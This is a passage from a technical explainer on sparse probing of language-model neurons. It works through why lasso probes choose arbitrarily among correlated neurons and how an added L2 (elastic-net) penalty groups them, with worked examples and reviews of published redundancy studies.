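A penalty can fix how many neurons are kept without fixing which ones. In the row for a product of 10, k barely changes, but the overlap rises from 0.25 to 0.69. Two draws of 500 texts give lists that share about 12 of 29 neurons, and two draws of 5,000 give lists that share about 23 of 28.

Larger samples make the selection more reliable. With 500 texts, a difference between class averages has a standard error of about 0.09 standard deviations, enough to reorder many nearly tied neurons. With 5,000 texts, the standard error is about 0.03.

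But some of the increase comes from overlap between the draws. The pool held 9,996 texts, so two random draws of 500 share about 5% of their texts, two of 5,000 share half, and two of 7,500 share three-quarters. Probes fitted to many of the same texts will select many of the same neurons, including neurons that fit those texts by chance. The sweep can't separate this effect from the gain in precision. Samples with no texts in common would avoid the overlap, but a pool of this size allows at most two such samples of about 5,000.

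The main experiments have the same limitation, because any two of the 15 training sets shared 75 to 80% of their texts. The sets of selected neurons had an average overlap of 0.67 to 0.76, depending on the generator. This measures how much the list changes when a fifth to a quarter of the texts change, and a fresh sample would probably change it more. Blicharz and Grunwald describe the overlap as 150 to 230 times what chance would give, but they calculated chance for neurons picked at random, which doesn't account for the shared texts.

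Overlap is also an awkward criterion for choosing λ1, because stronger penalties tend to raise it. At 7,500 texts, the overlap for GPT-4 fell from 0.81 with 18 neurons to 0.54 with 283, and an empty probe scores a perfect 1. The researchers therefore required at least 50 neurons per draw and chose the combination of C and N whose worst overlap across the six generators was highest. That gave C = 0.005 and N = 7,500, with a worst overlap of 0.676. At the same sample size, the next stronger penalty in the sweep failed the requirement, keeping 33 to 44 neurons according to the paper's results table (its text gives fewer than 22). The size of the resulting lists, 78 to 103 neurons in the sweep, therefore depends a good deal on the minimum of 50 and the spacing of the C values, and isn't an estimate of how many neurons carry the signal.

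### Choosing k first

If k is going to reflect the analyst's choices anyway, it can be simpler to choose it directly and search for the penalty that gives it. The search can start at the entry threshold, where k is zero, and lower λ1 until k passes the target. It then tries values in between. Since k moves in steps and can fall as well as rise, some targets may have no exact solution, so the search needs a tolerance. (Linguistic correlation analysis avoids the search by taking neurons from a ranking.)

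*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* uses this approach to test how few neurons are needed to distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. The researchers took 50,000 sentences from the Wall Street Journal and Project Gutenberg books and damaged a copy of each by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five neighbouring ones. The labels are noisy but mostly right. A language model that judged a sample accepted 93.7% of the originals and 6.3% of the damaged copies. The probes take as input the activations at the last token of each sentence, in six language models with roughly 1 to 9 billion parameters.

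Probes that use every neuron in one well-chosen layer generalized to sentences written for linguistic tests. On BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical point, the probes scored the grammatical sentence higher in about 80 to 88% of pairs, depending on the model, compared with about 75 to 80% for the models' own sentence probabilities. The probes did worse than the probabilities on pairs that differed only in plausibility, which suggests that the probes track grammar more than how likely a sentence is.

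The researchers joined the outputs of all layers, so a neuron is a coordinate of a layer's output. They set targets of 0.01%, 0.05%, 0.1% and 0.5% of all neurons and adjusted the L1 penalty until the number of neurons kept was within 5% of the target. The targets run from 4 to 164 neurons for the smallest model, which has 32,768, and from 16 to 753 for the largest, which has 150,528. At the lowest target, 5% is less than one neuron, so the search had to match the target exactly. Finding the neurons took about 8 hours, more than half the computing time for all the probing experiments.

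They then refitted each selected set with an L2 penalty, whose strength they chose on held-out sentences from the same synthetic data. For comparison, they refitted 30 random sets of the same size and averaged the results. They did not use the test sentences, which came from BLiMP and other benchmarks, for selection or refitting.

The selected neurons worked well even at 0.01%, or around ten neurons. Random sets also did clearly better than guessing. The selected neurons' advantage over random sets narrowed as the sets grew.

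One would expect that pattern if many neurons each carry a little of the signal. Suppose the two classes differ by 0.2 within-class standard deviations on a typical neuron and by 0.8 on a selected one, with independent noise in each neuron. Four random neurons would then classify 58% of sentences correctly, and four selected ones 79%. With 164 neurons, the random set would reach 90% and the selected set nearly 100%. Real neurons have correlated noise, which limits the accuracy of both sets, but random sets still catch up by combining weak evidence from many neurons.

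The researchers conclude that grammaticality "can potentially be localized to a handful of neurons". This holds for prediction, since a handful is enough for a useful probe. But the results for the random sets are evidence against the stronger reading that other neurons lack the information. The L1 penalty found a small group of neurons with an unusually large share of a widely spread signal.

The selected neurons came from many layers but were concentrated in the last one, whereas the best layers for a probe that read a whole layer were nearer the middle. Individual neurons in the last layer may each carry more of the signal, while the middle layers spread a stronger signal over many neurons. An L1 penalty would then favor the last layer, because every neuron the probe uses adds to the penalty. Random sets drawn with the same number of neurons from each layer would show how much of the advantage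 comes from the choice of layer and how much from the choice of neurons within it.

Fixing k makes lists from different models or properties easier to compare, but the search will return k neurons even when the labels are meaningless, because it lowers λ1 until k neurons enter. An analyst can check for this by reporting the final λ1 along with k, then repeating the search with shuffled labels. Reaching the same k with shuffled labels should require a much smaller λ1. If the two values of λ1 are close, the original list is probably mostly noise.

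## Why does an L1 probe choose arbitrarily among correlated neurons?

Suppose two neurons have identical activations, each has a covariance of 0.60 with the label, and λ1 is 0.10. Under the squared loss, the best total weight for the pair is 0.50. The weight pairs (0.50, 0), (0.25, 0.25) and (0.10, 0.40) all give the same predictions and have the same sum of absolute weights, so their loss and L1 penalty are the same. Zou and Hastie prove that every split of this total minimizes the objective as long as neither weight is negative.

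The split depends on the solver, even with the same data and penalty. Coordinate descent from zero selects only the neuron it updates first and gives it the whole 0.50, because that update brings the other neuron's gradient down to exactly λ1. The proximal gradient method updates both neurons together, so it selects both and gives each 0.25.

Exact ties can also arise when no predictor is an exact copy of another. Ryan Tibshirani (2012), in *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness*, built a dataset with five observations and ten predictors, in which the fourth predictor was the average of the second and third. One algorithm returned a solution with four nonzero weights and another returned one with three. He used linear programming to find the range of each weight across all solutions. The second predictor's weight ranged from 0.25 to 0.87, so every solution includes it. The third and fourth could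 each have a weight of zero, but not both at once.

### Near-duplicates

Real neurons are rarely identical, so suppose two standardized neurons have a correlation of 0.95. Their correlations with the standardized label are 0.60 and 0.57, and λ1 is again 0.10. A probe that uses only neuron 1 gives it a weight of 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50. Neuron 2 then has a covariance of 0.57 − 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.095 with the probe's errors. Since this is less than λ1, neuron 2 gets a weight of zero.

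With c₁ and c₂ for the two correlations with the label and ρ for the correlation between the neurons, neuron 2 stays out when

c₂ − λ1 ≤ ρ·(c₁ − λ1)

Here the left side is 0.47 and the right side is 0.475, so the condition barely holds. If the 0.60 and the 0.57 are swapped in another sample of the same size, neuron 2 gets a weight of 0.50 and neuron 1 gets zero.

The probe keeps both neurons in a narrow range between these two outcomes. With c₁ fixed at 0.60, c₂ must be between about 0.575 and 0.626. The weights are 0.45 and 0.05 when c₂ is 0.58, and equal when it is 0.60. Within this range, a change of 0.01 in c₂ moves each weight by about 0.10.

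The choice is so sensitive because the alternatives are almost equally good. The table gives the objective (half the average squared error plus the penalty) for the original correlations of 0.60 and 0.57.

| Weights | Objective |
|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.500 |
| (0, 0.47) | 0.390 |
| (0.25, 0.25) | 0.379 |
| (0.50, 0) | 0.375 |

Using neuron 2 alone achieves 88% of the possible improvement over an empty probe, and an even split achieves about 96%. A solver that stops early can easily return both neurons here, although the exact solution has only one. (An added L2 penalty can make it worthwhile to keep both.)

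### What "arbitrary" means here

Zou and Hastie write that the lasso "does not care which one is selected" from a highly correlated group. This is literally true of identical neurons. When neurons are nearly identical, the lasso does favor one, but the differences that determine its choice may be due to chance in the sample.

Tibshirani shows that if the predictors come from a continuous distribution, the lasso has a unique solution with probability one. This holds for any positive λ1, for both logistic and squared loss, and even when neurons outnumber examples. Activations are close enough to continuous that exact ties should be rare, unless the analyst has rounded or binarized them. Two solvers run to convergence on the same texts should therefore select the same neurons.

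A new sample, however, can change which neuron looks like the better predictor. Suppose 0.60 and 0.57 are the true correlations and all the variables are normally distributed. Neuron 2 will then look better in about one in eight samples of 100 examples, but in fewer than one in 200 samples of 500 examples. More data quickly makes this error rare, but a probe on thousands of neurons compares many such pairs, some with much smaller differences. For instance, when Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) resampled their training data in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, the average Jaccard overlap between the selected sets was only 0.45 to 0.69.

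A neuron that the probe consistently leaves out may still predict the label well. In the example, neuron 2's correlation with the label (0.57) is exactly its correlation with neuron 1 (0.95) times neuron 1's correlation with the label (0.60), so neuron 2 predicts the label only through what it shares with neuron 1. With a large sample, the probe will reliably choose neuron 1, even though neuron 2 alone explains 32% of the variance in the label, compared with 36% for neuron 1.

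### A failure that more data doesn't cure

With three or more neurons, the lasso can go on selecting a wrong neuron however large the sample. Call a neuron relevant if it has a nonzero weight in the best unpenalized probe, fitted with unlimited data, and irrelevant if it adds nothing once the relevant neurons are in. Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, worked out when the lasso finds exactly the relevant ones. Their answer, the irrepresentable condition, applies to each irrelevant neuron separately. Predict that neuron's activation from the relevant neurons by ordinary regression, and call the coefficients a₁, a₂ and so on. If w₁, w₂ and so on are the relevant neurons' true weights, the condition is

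|a₁·sign(w₁) + a₂·sign(w₂) + …| < 1

This follows from the rule for zero weights. Suppose the probe has kept only the relevant neurons, with the right signs. Each one's covariance with the probe's errors is then exactly λ1 in size and has the same sign as its weight. The irrelevant neuron is a mixture of the relevant ones plus something unrelated to the label, so its covariance with the errors is λ1 times the sum above. The probe leaves it out only if that covariance is no larger than λ1. λ1 cancels, so if the sum is greater than 1, no choice of penalty lets the probe keep the relevant neurons with the right signs and exclude the irrelevant one.

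In Zhao and Yu's example, neurons 1 and 2 are uncorrelated and have true weights of 2 and 3. Neuron 3 is irrelevant, but it is a blend of the other two:

x₃ = ⅔·x₁ + ⅔·x₂ + ⅓·noise

The sum is 4/3, so the condition fails. These are the L1 weights with unlimited data:

| λ1 | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 (irrelevant) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.80 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
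| 0.10 | 1.70 | 2.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.01 | 1.97 | 2.97 | 0.03 |

Neuron 3 enters first because it has the highest covariance with the label, and it never leaves. The L1 penalty is proportional to the total absolute weight, and a unit of weight on neuron 3, the blend, partly replaces weight on both relevant neurons. More data would not change this, because the table already uses the exact correlations. Zhao and Yu got the same result when they ran the lasso on 1,000 simulated observations. When they changed neuron 1's true weight to −2, which makes the sum zero, the lasso excluded neuron 3 at a suitable penalty.

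The failure is less serious for a ranking than for a list of nonzero weights. At λ1 = 0.10, neuron 3 still has a nonzero weight, but it ranks well below the other two. Zhao and Yu also suggest letting the lasso select too many predictors and then searching those for the best subset. This procedure found the right model in their simulations.

With only two predictors, the condition always holds unless they are perfectly correlated, which is why more data settled the choice between 0.60 and 0.57. The condition becomes harder to meet as the number of relevant predictors grows. Zhao and Yu generated random correlation matrices for 256 predictors. With 32 relevant predictors, 19.5% of the matrices met the condition, and with 64, none did. Activations don't have random correlations, so these percentages don't carry over to language models. For any data, however, the condition holds if every correlation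 is smaller than 1/(2q − 1), where q is the number of relevant predictors. For ten relevant neurons, this limit is about 0.05, which is unrealistically low for a layer of a language model.

### No more neurons than examples

When there are more neurons than examples, the lasso also selects at most n neurons, where n is the number of examples, however weak the penalty. Each neuron's activations form a list of n numbers, and any n + 1 such lists are linearly dependent, so weight can shift among those neurons without changing any prediction. At least one of the two possible directions of this shift doesn't raise the penalty, and the shift can continue in that direction until some neuron's weight reaches zero.

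An L1 probe trained on 200 labelled sentences can keep at most 200 of BERT's 9,216 neurons. If 1,000 neurons encode the property, the probe must leave out at least 800 of them. Blicharz and Grunwald trained on 6,000 texts and kept fewer than 100 neurons, far below the limit. The limit applies to the exact solution, so a probe trained with Adam can have more nonzero weights than training examples.

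### Why networks contain correlated neurons

The architecture is one source of correlation between coordinates of layer outputs. Each transformer layer adds an update to the previous layer's output, so much of a coordinate's value carries over to the same coordinate in the next layer. The inputs to a probe that uses all the layers at once therefore include several similar activations for each coordinate.

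Feed-forward units have no such direct link, but they can also be near-duplicates. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) reports 105 units that respond to the marker at the beginning of a text, and several near-duplicates for many single words. One possible cause is weight decay, an L2 penalty on the network's own weights during training. The squared output weight is 4 for one unit with a weight of 2, but totals only 2 for two units with weights of 1, so spreading a computation over several units reduces the penalty. Several units with partly independent errors could also give a more reliable signal together. Or the near-duplicates may respond alike to common inputs while each handles different rare ones. The paper finds very few units with nearly the same weights, which favors the last two explanations over literal copying.

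Dropout, which switches off random units during training, makes a network less likely to rely on any one of them. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021), a survey, describes a comparison of two models built on GloVe word vectors. The one trained without dropout had specialized neurons for word frequency, while the one trained with dropout encoded this information more redundantly.

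Such redundancy can matter to the network's output as well as to a probe. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) examines six feed-forward neurons involved in a pattern of "an" plus a vowel. The researchers switched off the other feed-forward neurons in the same six layers, except for a set that is always active, and tested all 64 subsets of the six. A few of the six could replace even the neuron with the largest individual effect, which the researchers call "redundant voting". The amount of redundancy differed between groups of neurons.

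### How much redundancy BERT and XLNet contain

Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, measured the correlation between every pair of neurons within BERT and within XLNet, another transformer of similar size. They counted each coordinate of the embedding layer and the 12 layers above it as a neuron, which gave 9,984 neurons per model, and recorded activations on about 44,000 words of newspaper text. They grouped neurons that were strongly correlated, whether positively or negatively, and kept one neuron at random from each group. They then trained classifiers on these neurons for four tasks that label words, such as part-of-speech tagging, and seven that judge sentences or sentence pairs.

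The table shows the BERT results. The first column gives the approximate average absolute correlation that neurons needed to share a group.

| Correlation within groups | Neurons kept, part of speech | Accuracy | Neurons kept, average of 11 tasks | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no grouping | 9,984 | 95.7% | 9,984 | 88.3% |
| 0.7 | 2,556 | 96.2% | 4,935 | 88.3% |
| 0.5 | 1,215 | 96.4% | 2,800 | 88.2% |
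| 0.3 | 792 | 96.2% | 1,488 | 88.2% |
| 0.1 | 443 | 95.6% | 659 | 72.5% |

The paper's main figure, that 85% of BERT's neurons are redundant, comes from the 0.3 row. Neurons correlated at 0.3 are far from duplicates, so the figure means that a classifier can work without those neurons, not that each has a close copy. At 0.7, where the neurons in a group are similar, about half of all neurons can be removed on average, and three-quarters for part of speech. More neurons remain for the sentence tasks, partly because those tasks use different activations, from the [CLS] token of models fine-tuned on each task.

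Averaged over all 11 tasks, XLNet keeps about 1,514 neurons, an 85% reduction, the same as for BERT. The paper reports that 92% of XLNet's neurons are removable, but the average number of neurons in its results table covers only the four word-labelling tasks, while the average accuracy covers all 11.

The experiment is good evidence that the information is redundant, but weaker evidence that correlated groups are the right way to describe the redundancy. A random set of 792 neurons might also do well, because BERT's layers have 768 neurons each, and every layer from the second to the twelfth scores between 95.1% and 96.3% on part of speech by itself. Correlated neurons do tend to be in nearby layers, though. When the groups required a correlation of about 0.7, roughly 95% contained only neurons from the same layer or neighbouring layers.

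### What a zero weight leaves open

A zero weight therefore doesn't show that a neuron lacks the information. An L1 part-of-speech probe trained on all of BERT's layers will give zero weight to most of the neurons in layers that would each be enough for the task alone.

Blicharz and Grunwald's data contain many such neurons. Besides selecting neurons with L1, they scored each neuron by how well its activation alone separates machine-written from human text. The score was AUC-ROC, the probability that a random machine-written text has a higher activation than a random human one. They kept neurons that scored above 0.7 or below 0.3. For four of the text generators, this gave 238 to 784 neurons, compared with 58 to 74 for L1. The two selections had few neurons in common, so the L1 probes left out most of the individually informative neurons.

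Replacing the L1 neurons' activations with averages barely affected a probe on all the neurons. Doing the same with the second selection lowered that probe's accuracy by 0.52 to 6.90 percentage points. The second selection was 4 to 13 times as large, which probably explains part of the difference. Blicharz and Grunwald consider the L1 list better for studying mechanisms because it is shorter and less likely to contain near-duplicates. The shorter list is easier to inspect, but if the network uses several near-duplicates together, a list with only one of them describes the mechanism incompletely.

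Other work suggests that many neurons well below the top of a ranking are also informative. *Neuron Empirical Gradient* (2024) ranks the 352,256 feed-forward neurons of the language model Llama2-7B by how well they indicate the answers to language tasks. The accuracy of probes built on successive groups of 64 neurons fell only gradually down the ranking, and even the lowest groups beat random guessing. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) trained a linear probe on a random 20% of the 2,048 neurons in an image model's second-to-last layer. Its accuracy at sorting photographs into ten classes was within 5% of that of a probe on the whole layer. Training methods that reduce correlations between neurons didn't remove this redundancy, but narrower layers had less of it. Fan and colleagues conclude that different sets of neurons can learn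 the same concept and that no single set is the correct one.

The arbitrary choice doesn't matter to someone who only wants a small detector, because one neuron per correlated group is enough and near-duplicates add little accuracy. Dalvi and colleagues tested this in 2020 by keeping one neuron from each group and ranking those that remained. On judging whether a sentence answers a question, a probe using ten neurons from a fine-tuned BERT scored 89.1%, compared with 90.2% using all 9,984. Fine-tuning on the task had probably concentrated the relevant information in fewer neurons, so a probe on an ordinary pretrained model may need more.

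Keeping only one representative of a group of correlated neurons loses more signal when the correlation within the group is weaker. Suppose two neurons each have a correlation of 0.585 with the label. If their correlation with each other is 0.95, averaging them raises the correlation with the label only to 0.592. If it is 0.30, the average reaches 0.73, so dropping one neuron loses a lot of signal. Relying on a single representative is also riskier on new kinds of text. Two neurons that agree on the training texts may respond differently to rarer inputs, and we can't tell from the training data which of them will keep tracking the property.

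## What changes when an L2 penalty is added?

If two neurons have identical activations and their weights must sum to 1, the splits (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) give the same predictions and the same L1 penalty. Their sums of squares are 1 and 0.5, so an L2 term with any λ2 above zero penalizes the first split twice as heavily and makes the even split the only optimum. Zou and Hastie prove this by showing that if the two weights differed, replacing each with their average would leave every prediction unchanged and lower the penalty.

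### The near-duplicates again

The earlier near-duplicates had a correlation of 0.95 with each other and correlations of 0.60 and 0.57 with the label. With λ1 = 0.10, the lasso gave them weights of 0.50 and 0. If both weights are positive, the elastic-net solution satisfies

(1 + λ2)·w₁ + ρ·w₂ = c₁ − λ1

ρ·w₁ + (1 + λ2)·w₂ = c₂ − λ1

where ρ is again the correlation between the neurons and c₁ and c₂ are their correlations with the label. For λ2 = 0.5, the right-hand sides are 0.50 and 0.47, and the weights come out at about 0.23 and 0.17.

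| λ2 | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Correlation of the probe's output with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.600 |
| 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.03 | 0.600 |
| 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.598 |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.594 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.593 |

Neuron 2 enters once λ2 passes about 0.011. Subtracting one equation from the other shows what controls the gap between the weights:

w₁ − w₂ = (c₁ − c₂) / (1 − ρ + λ2)

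Without the L2 term, the denominator is only 0.05, so a small difference between the neurons becomes a large difference between their weights. With λ2 = 0.5, the denominator is 0.55, and a change of 0.01 in c₂ moves neuron 2's weight by about 0.011, compared with 0.10 in the narrow range where the lasso kept both neurons. If a new sample swaps the 0.60 and the 0.57, the neurons swap weights of 0.23 and 0.17 instead of 0.50 and 0.

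The formula implies, as a rule of thumb, that grouping is strong when λ2 is large compared with 1 − ρ. A weak L2 term therefore groups only neurons whose activations are almost perfectly correlated.

### The grouping theorem

Zou and Hastie's theorem extends this to a pair of neurons in a probe with any number of others. It assumes squared loss, standardized activations, a centred label, and two weights that are nonzero and have the same sign. If s is the label's standard deviation, then

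|w_i − w_j| ≤ (s/λ2)·√(2(1 − ρ))

If two neurons have a correlation near −1, flipping the sign of one makes the theorem apply, so their weights are nearly equal in size and opposite in sign.

The proof starts from the condition for a nonzero weight. At the minimum, neuron i's covariance with the probe's errors equals λ1·sign(w_i) + λ2·w_i. Subtracting the same condition for neuron j cancels the λ1 terms, because the signs agree:

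λ2·(w_i − w_j) = cov(x_i − x_j, errors)

A covariance can't be larger than the product of the two standard deviations. For the difference between two standardized neurons, the standard deviation is √(2(1 − ρ)). For the errors, it is at most s, because otherwise a probe with all its weights at zero would have a lower objective. Dividing by λ2 gives the bound. (The theorem as printed scales by the sum of the absolute labels, but the proof uses their Euclidean length, which leads to the version above.)

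*On grouping effect of elastic net* (Zhou, 2013) shows that the same bound also holds for weights of opposite sign, and tightens it for models that fit the data well. The subtraction still works if one of the weights is zero, so if a neuron's weight is larger than the bound, its near-duplicate must have a nonzero weight. The proof carries over to logistic probes, with s replaced by 1, because the error y − p is never larger than 1.

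The bound is loose, though. With a standardized label, it gives these limits on the difference between two weights:

| Correlation between the neurons | λ2 = 0.5 | λ2 = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.63 | 6.3 |
| 0.99 | 0.28 | 2.8 |
| 0.999 | 0.09 | 0.89 |
| 0.9999 | 0.03 | 0.28 |

In the worked example, the two weights differed by 0.055, less than a tenth of the limit of 0.63, and both were below 0.25 anyway. At λ2 = 0.5, the bound is useful for weights of that size only when the correlation is around 0.999. No single weight can exceed 1/λ2, so the bound adds nothing for correlations of 0.5 or less. The theorem explains why grouping happens, but it rarely guarantees much about a particular pair of neurons in a language model.

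### The coordinate update and double shrinkage

Coordinate descent needs only one change to handle the L2 term. Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2010), in *Regularization Paths for Generalized Linear Models via Coordinate Descent*, give the update for standardized predictors and squared loss:

w_j ← sign(z_j)·max(|z_j| − λ1, 0) / (1 + λ2)

Here z_j is the covariance between neuron j and what the other neurons leave unexplained. The solver soft-thresholds z_j as before and then divides by 1 + λ2. For the near-duplicates with λ2 = 0.5, the first pass gives neuron 1 a weight of 0.50/1.5 = 0.33. Neuron 2 then has a covariance of 0.57 − 0.95 × 0.33 = 0.253, which is above λ1, so neuron 2 gets a weight of 0.10. The second pass gives 0.27 and 0.14, and the weights settle at 0.23 and 0.17. Starting with neuron 2 gives the same final weights.

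For a logistic probe, the solver applies this update to a quadratic approximation of the loss, and a weighted variance replaces the 1 in the denominator. With balanced classes and all weights at zero, that variance is 0.25. The same λ2 is therefore about four times as large relative to the variance as it is under squared loss, and the relevant comparison is between λ2 and (1 − ρ)/4.

The update also shows that the elastic net shrinks weights twice. Suppose a neuron is uncorrelated with the rest and would have a weight of 0.50 without a penalty. The L1 penalty, with λ1 = 0.10, reduces this to 0.40, and the L2 penalty, with λ2 = 0.5, reduces it to 0.27. Zou and Hastie called this version the naive elastic net. They multiplied its weights by 1 + λ2, which restores the 0.40, and reserved the name "elastic net" for the corrected version.

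In their simulations, the correction lowers prediction error less consistently than the name "naive" for the uncorrected version suggests. The table gives the median prediction error over 50 simulated datasets for each design.

| Simulated data | Lasso | Naive | Corrected | Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 predictors, 3 relevant | 3.06 | 5.70 | 2.51 | 4.49 |
| 8 predictors, all equally relevant | 3.87 | 2.73 | 3.16 | 2.84 |
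| 40 predictors, 20 relevant, all correlated at 0.5 | 65.0 | 41.0 | 56.6 | 39.5 |
| 40 predictors, 15 relevant in three tight groups | 46.6 | 45.9 | 34.5 | 64.5 |

The corrected elastic net beat the lasso in all four designs, but the naive version beat the corrected one in two of them. One reason is that the correction multiplies every weight by 1 + λ2, while the L2 term shrinks the total weight of a group of correlated predictors by less than that factor, so the corrected total is too large. For example, the near-duplicates had a total weight of 0.40, and multiplying by 1.5 raises it to 0.59, more than the lasso's 0.50.

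The rescaling correction hardly matters for selecting neurons, because it multiplies every weight by the same number and so changes neither which weights are zero nor how they rank. A refit replaces the weights anyway. Friedman and colleagues dropped the distinction between the naive and corrected versions, and the scikit-learn objective has no rescaling either, so "elastic net" in current software means the naive version.

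### More neurons than examples

The lasso can't select more neurons than there are examples, because beyond that point weight can shift between neurons without changing the objective until one neuron's weight reaches zero. With an L2 penalty, the same shift changes the sum of squared weights, which usually reaches its minimum before any weight reaches zero, so the elastic net can select more neurons than there are examples.

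Adding an L2 penalty lets a lasso probe select more neurons than there are examples. Zou and Hastie show this by rewriting the elastic net as a lasso on a larger dataset. For each neuron, they add one artificial example in which only that neuron is active and the label is 0. Any weight on the neuron causes an error on its artificial example, and the squared errors add up to the L2 penalty. A lasso can select at most as many neurons as it has examples. With n real examples and d neurons, the larger dataset has n + d examples, so this limit no longer excludes any neuron.

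They also applied the method to leukaemia data, with 7,129 genes and 38 training samples. The elastic net selected 45 genes, while a lasso could have selected at most 38. The elastic net classified all 34 test samples correctly, with a λ2 of only 0.01.

### From pure L1 to pure L2

Software usually takes a total strength and an L1 share instead of λ1 and λ2. Lowering the share at a fixed total raises λ2, which brings in the partners of selected neurons, and lowers λ1, which brings in weak neurons. The next table uses a total of 0.40 and adds a third neuron, which is uncorrelated with the two near-duplicates and has a correlation of only 0.12 with the label.

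| L1 share | λ1 | λ2 | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 3 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 3 |

Only neuron 2 enters because of grouping. Neuron 3 enters because the L1 penalty is weaker, and a lasso with the same λ1 of 0.08 would also have selected it. Comparing a lasso and an elastic net at the same total strength therefore mixes up the effects of grouping and a weaker L1 penalty. Holding λ1 fixed, or comparing lists of the same length, separates them better.

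If λ1 stays fixed and λ2 grows very large, all the elastic net's weights shrink toward zero. After rescaling, each weight approaches its neuron's own covariance with the label, soft-thresholded by λ1, so the probe selects every neuron whose covariance is larger than λ1, even if those neurons are correlated with each other. For the near-duplicates, the rescaled weights approach 0.50 and 0.47. The elastic net therefore ranges from the lasso, where correlated neurons affect each other's weights, to a filter that scores each neuron alone. In one of Zou and Hastie's examples, which used eight clinical measures from prostate cancer patients, cross-validation chose λ2 = 1,000, which is effectively the filter.

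The L2 term encourages the probe to give similar weights to neurons with similar activations. If a property is spread over many uncorrelated neurons that each carry a little of it, the L2 term doesn't group them, and whether the probe selects them depends on λ1. Papers on neurons often describe the mix of L1 and L2 differently. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues, 2020) presents it as a balance between focused neurons (L1) and distributed ones (L2), which is only partly right.

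### What grouping costs

A probe can't select both the shortest useful list of neurons and every neuron in a correlated group. In the near-duplicate example, one neuron is enough to predict the label, but the complete group has two. In Zou and Hastie's simulation with three tight groups of five relevant predictors and 25 irrelevant ones, the lasso selected a median of 11 predictors and the elastic net 16. They write that the elastic net behaved like an "oracle" that knows the right answer. Its median is close to the correct 15, but the count doesn't show which predictors it selected.

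Grouping can also make false selections worse. In Zhao and Yu's example, where neuron 3 was an irrelevant blend of neurons 1 and 2, the lasso weights at λ1 = 0.10 were 1.70, 2.70 and 0.30. Adding λ2 = 0.5 changes them to 0.73, 1.39 and 1.21. The irrelevant neuron now ranks above neuron 1 because the L2 term spreads weight across correlated neurons. This is an error if the goal is to find the sources of the signal, but it may not be if the goal is to list every neuron that carries it.

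#### Large groups can sink in a ranking

Friedman and colleagues note that under ridge regression, each of m identical predictors gets 1/m of the weight that one would get alone. This is accurate when λ2 is small. Under squared loss, each copy's exact elastic-net weight is (c − λ1)/(m + λ2), where c is its correlation with the label.

Suppose ten identical neurons each have a correlation of 0.60 with the label, and an eleventh neuron, uncorrelated with them, has a correlation of 0.20. With λ1 = 0.10 and λ2 = 0.5, each of the ten gets a weight of 0.50/10.5 = 0.048, and the eleventh gets 0.10/1.5 = 0.067. The eleventh neuron therefore ranks first by weight, although it explains 4% of the variance in the label and the group explains 36%. A lasso solved by coordinate descent would give one of the ten a weight of 0.50 and the eleventh 0.10. With these correlations and penalties, each identical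 neuron ranks below the eleventh whenever the group has eight or more members.

Keeping only the few neurons with the largest weights can exclude the most informative group entirely. Keeping every neuron with a nonzero weight avoids this problem, because all eleven neurons stay in. Another remedy is to cluster the neurons by correlation first and rank the clusters by total weight.

This effect may help explain why Cavus and colleagues found little overlap between the neurons selected by pure L1 and pure L2 probes. They looked for feed-forward neurons in Gemma 3 4B, a small language model, that predict whether its answers are hallucinated. They chose neurons with an L1 probe, then trained an L2 probe on the same activations and took the same number of its top-ranked neurons. The lists shared 1 neuron of 10 on one question set, 2 of 8 on another and 0 of 4 on a third. Of the 22 L1 neurons,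 19 had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the L1 probe had left out.

Cavus and colleagues interpret the disagreement between L1 and L2 as a sign of correlated neurons. The math supports this, since L1 and L2 would rank standardized neurons in the same order under squared loss if the neurons were all uncorrelated. But with 348,160 neurons and at most 2,000 questions per set, many of the correlations could be due to chance. The researchers didn't test an elastic net, which might have shown whether neurons correlated with the L1 selections would also be selected.

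#### Two strengths to tune

The elastic net adds a second setting, λ2, and accuracy is a poor guide for choosing it. In the near-duplicate example, raising λ2 from 0 to 2 changes the weights from (0.50, 0) to (0.13, 0.12) but lowers the correlation between the probe's output and the label only from 0.600 to 0.593.

Zou and Hastie suggest trying a few values of λ2, such as 0, 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100, and cross-validating the L1 strength for each. For linguistic probes, *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?* (2021) describes a grid search over the L1 and L2 strengths that aims to maintain the accuracy of a classifier without penalties. Many settings can maintain that accuracy but rank the neurons differently.

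It may be better to choose λ2 based on how strongly neurons must be correlated to count as a group. For example, including neurons correlated at 0.9 or more requires a λ2 of at least 0.1 under squared loss, or about 0.025 for a logistic probe, by the rule of thumb. The analyst can then adjust λ1 to control how many neurons are selected, and check whether the same ones are selected again on separate samples.

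### The lasso and the elastic net on real data

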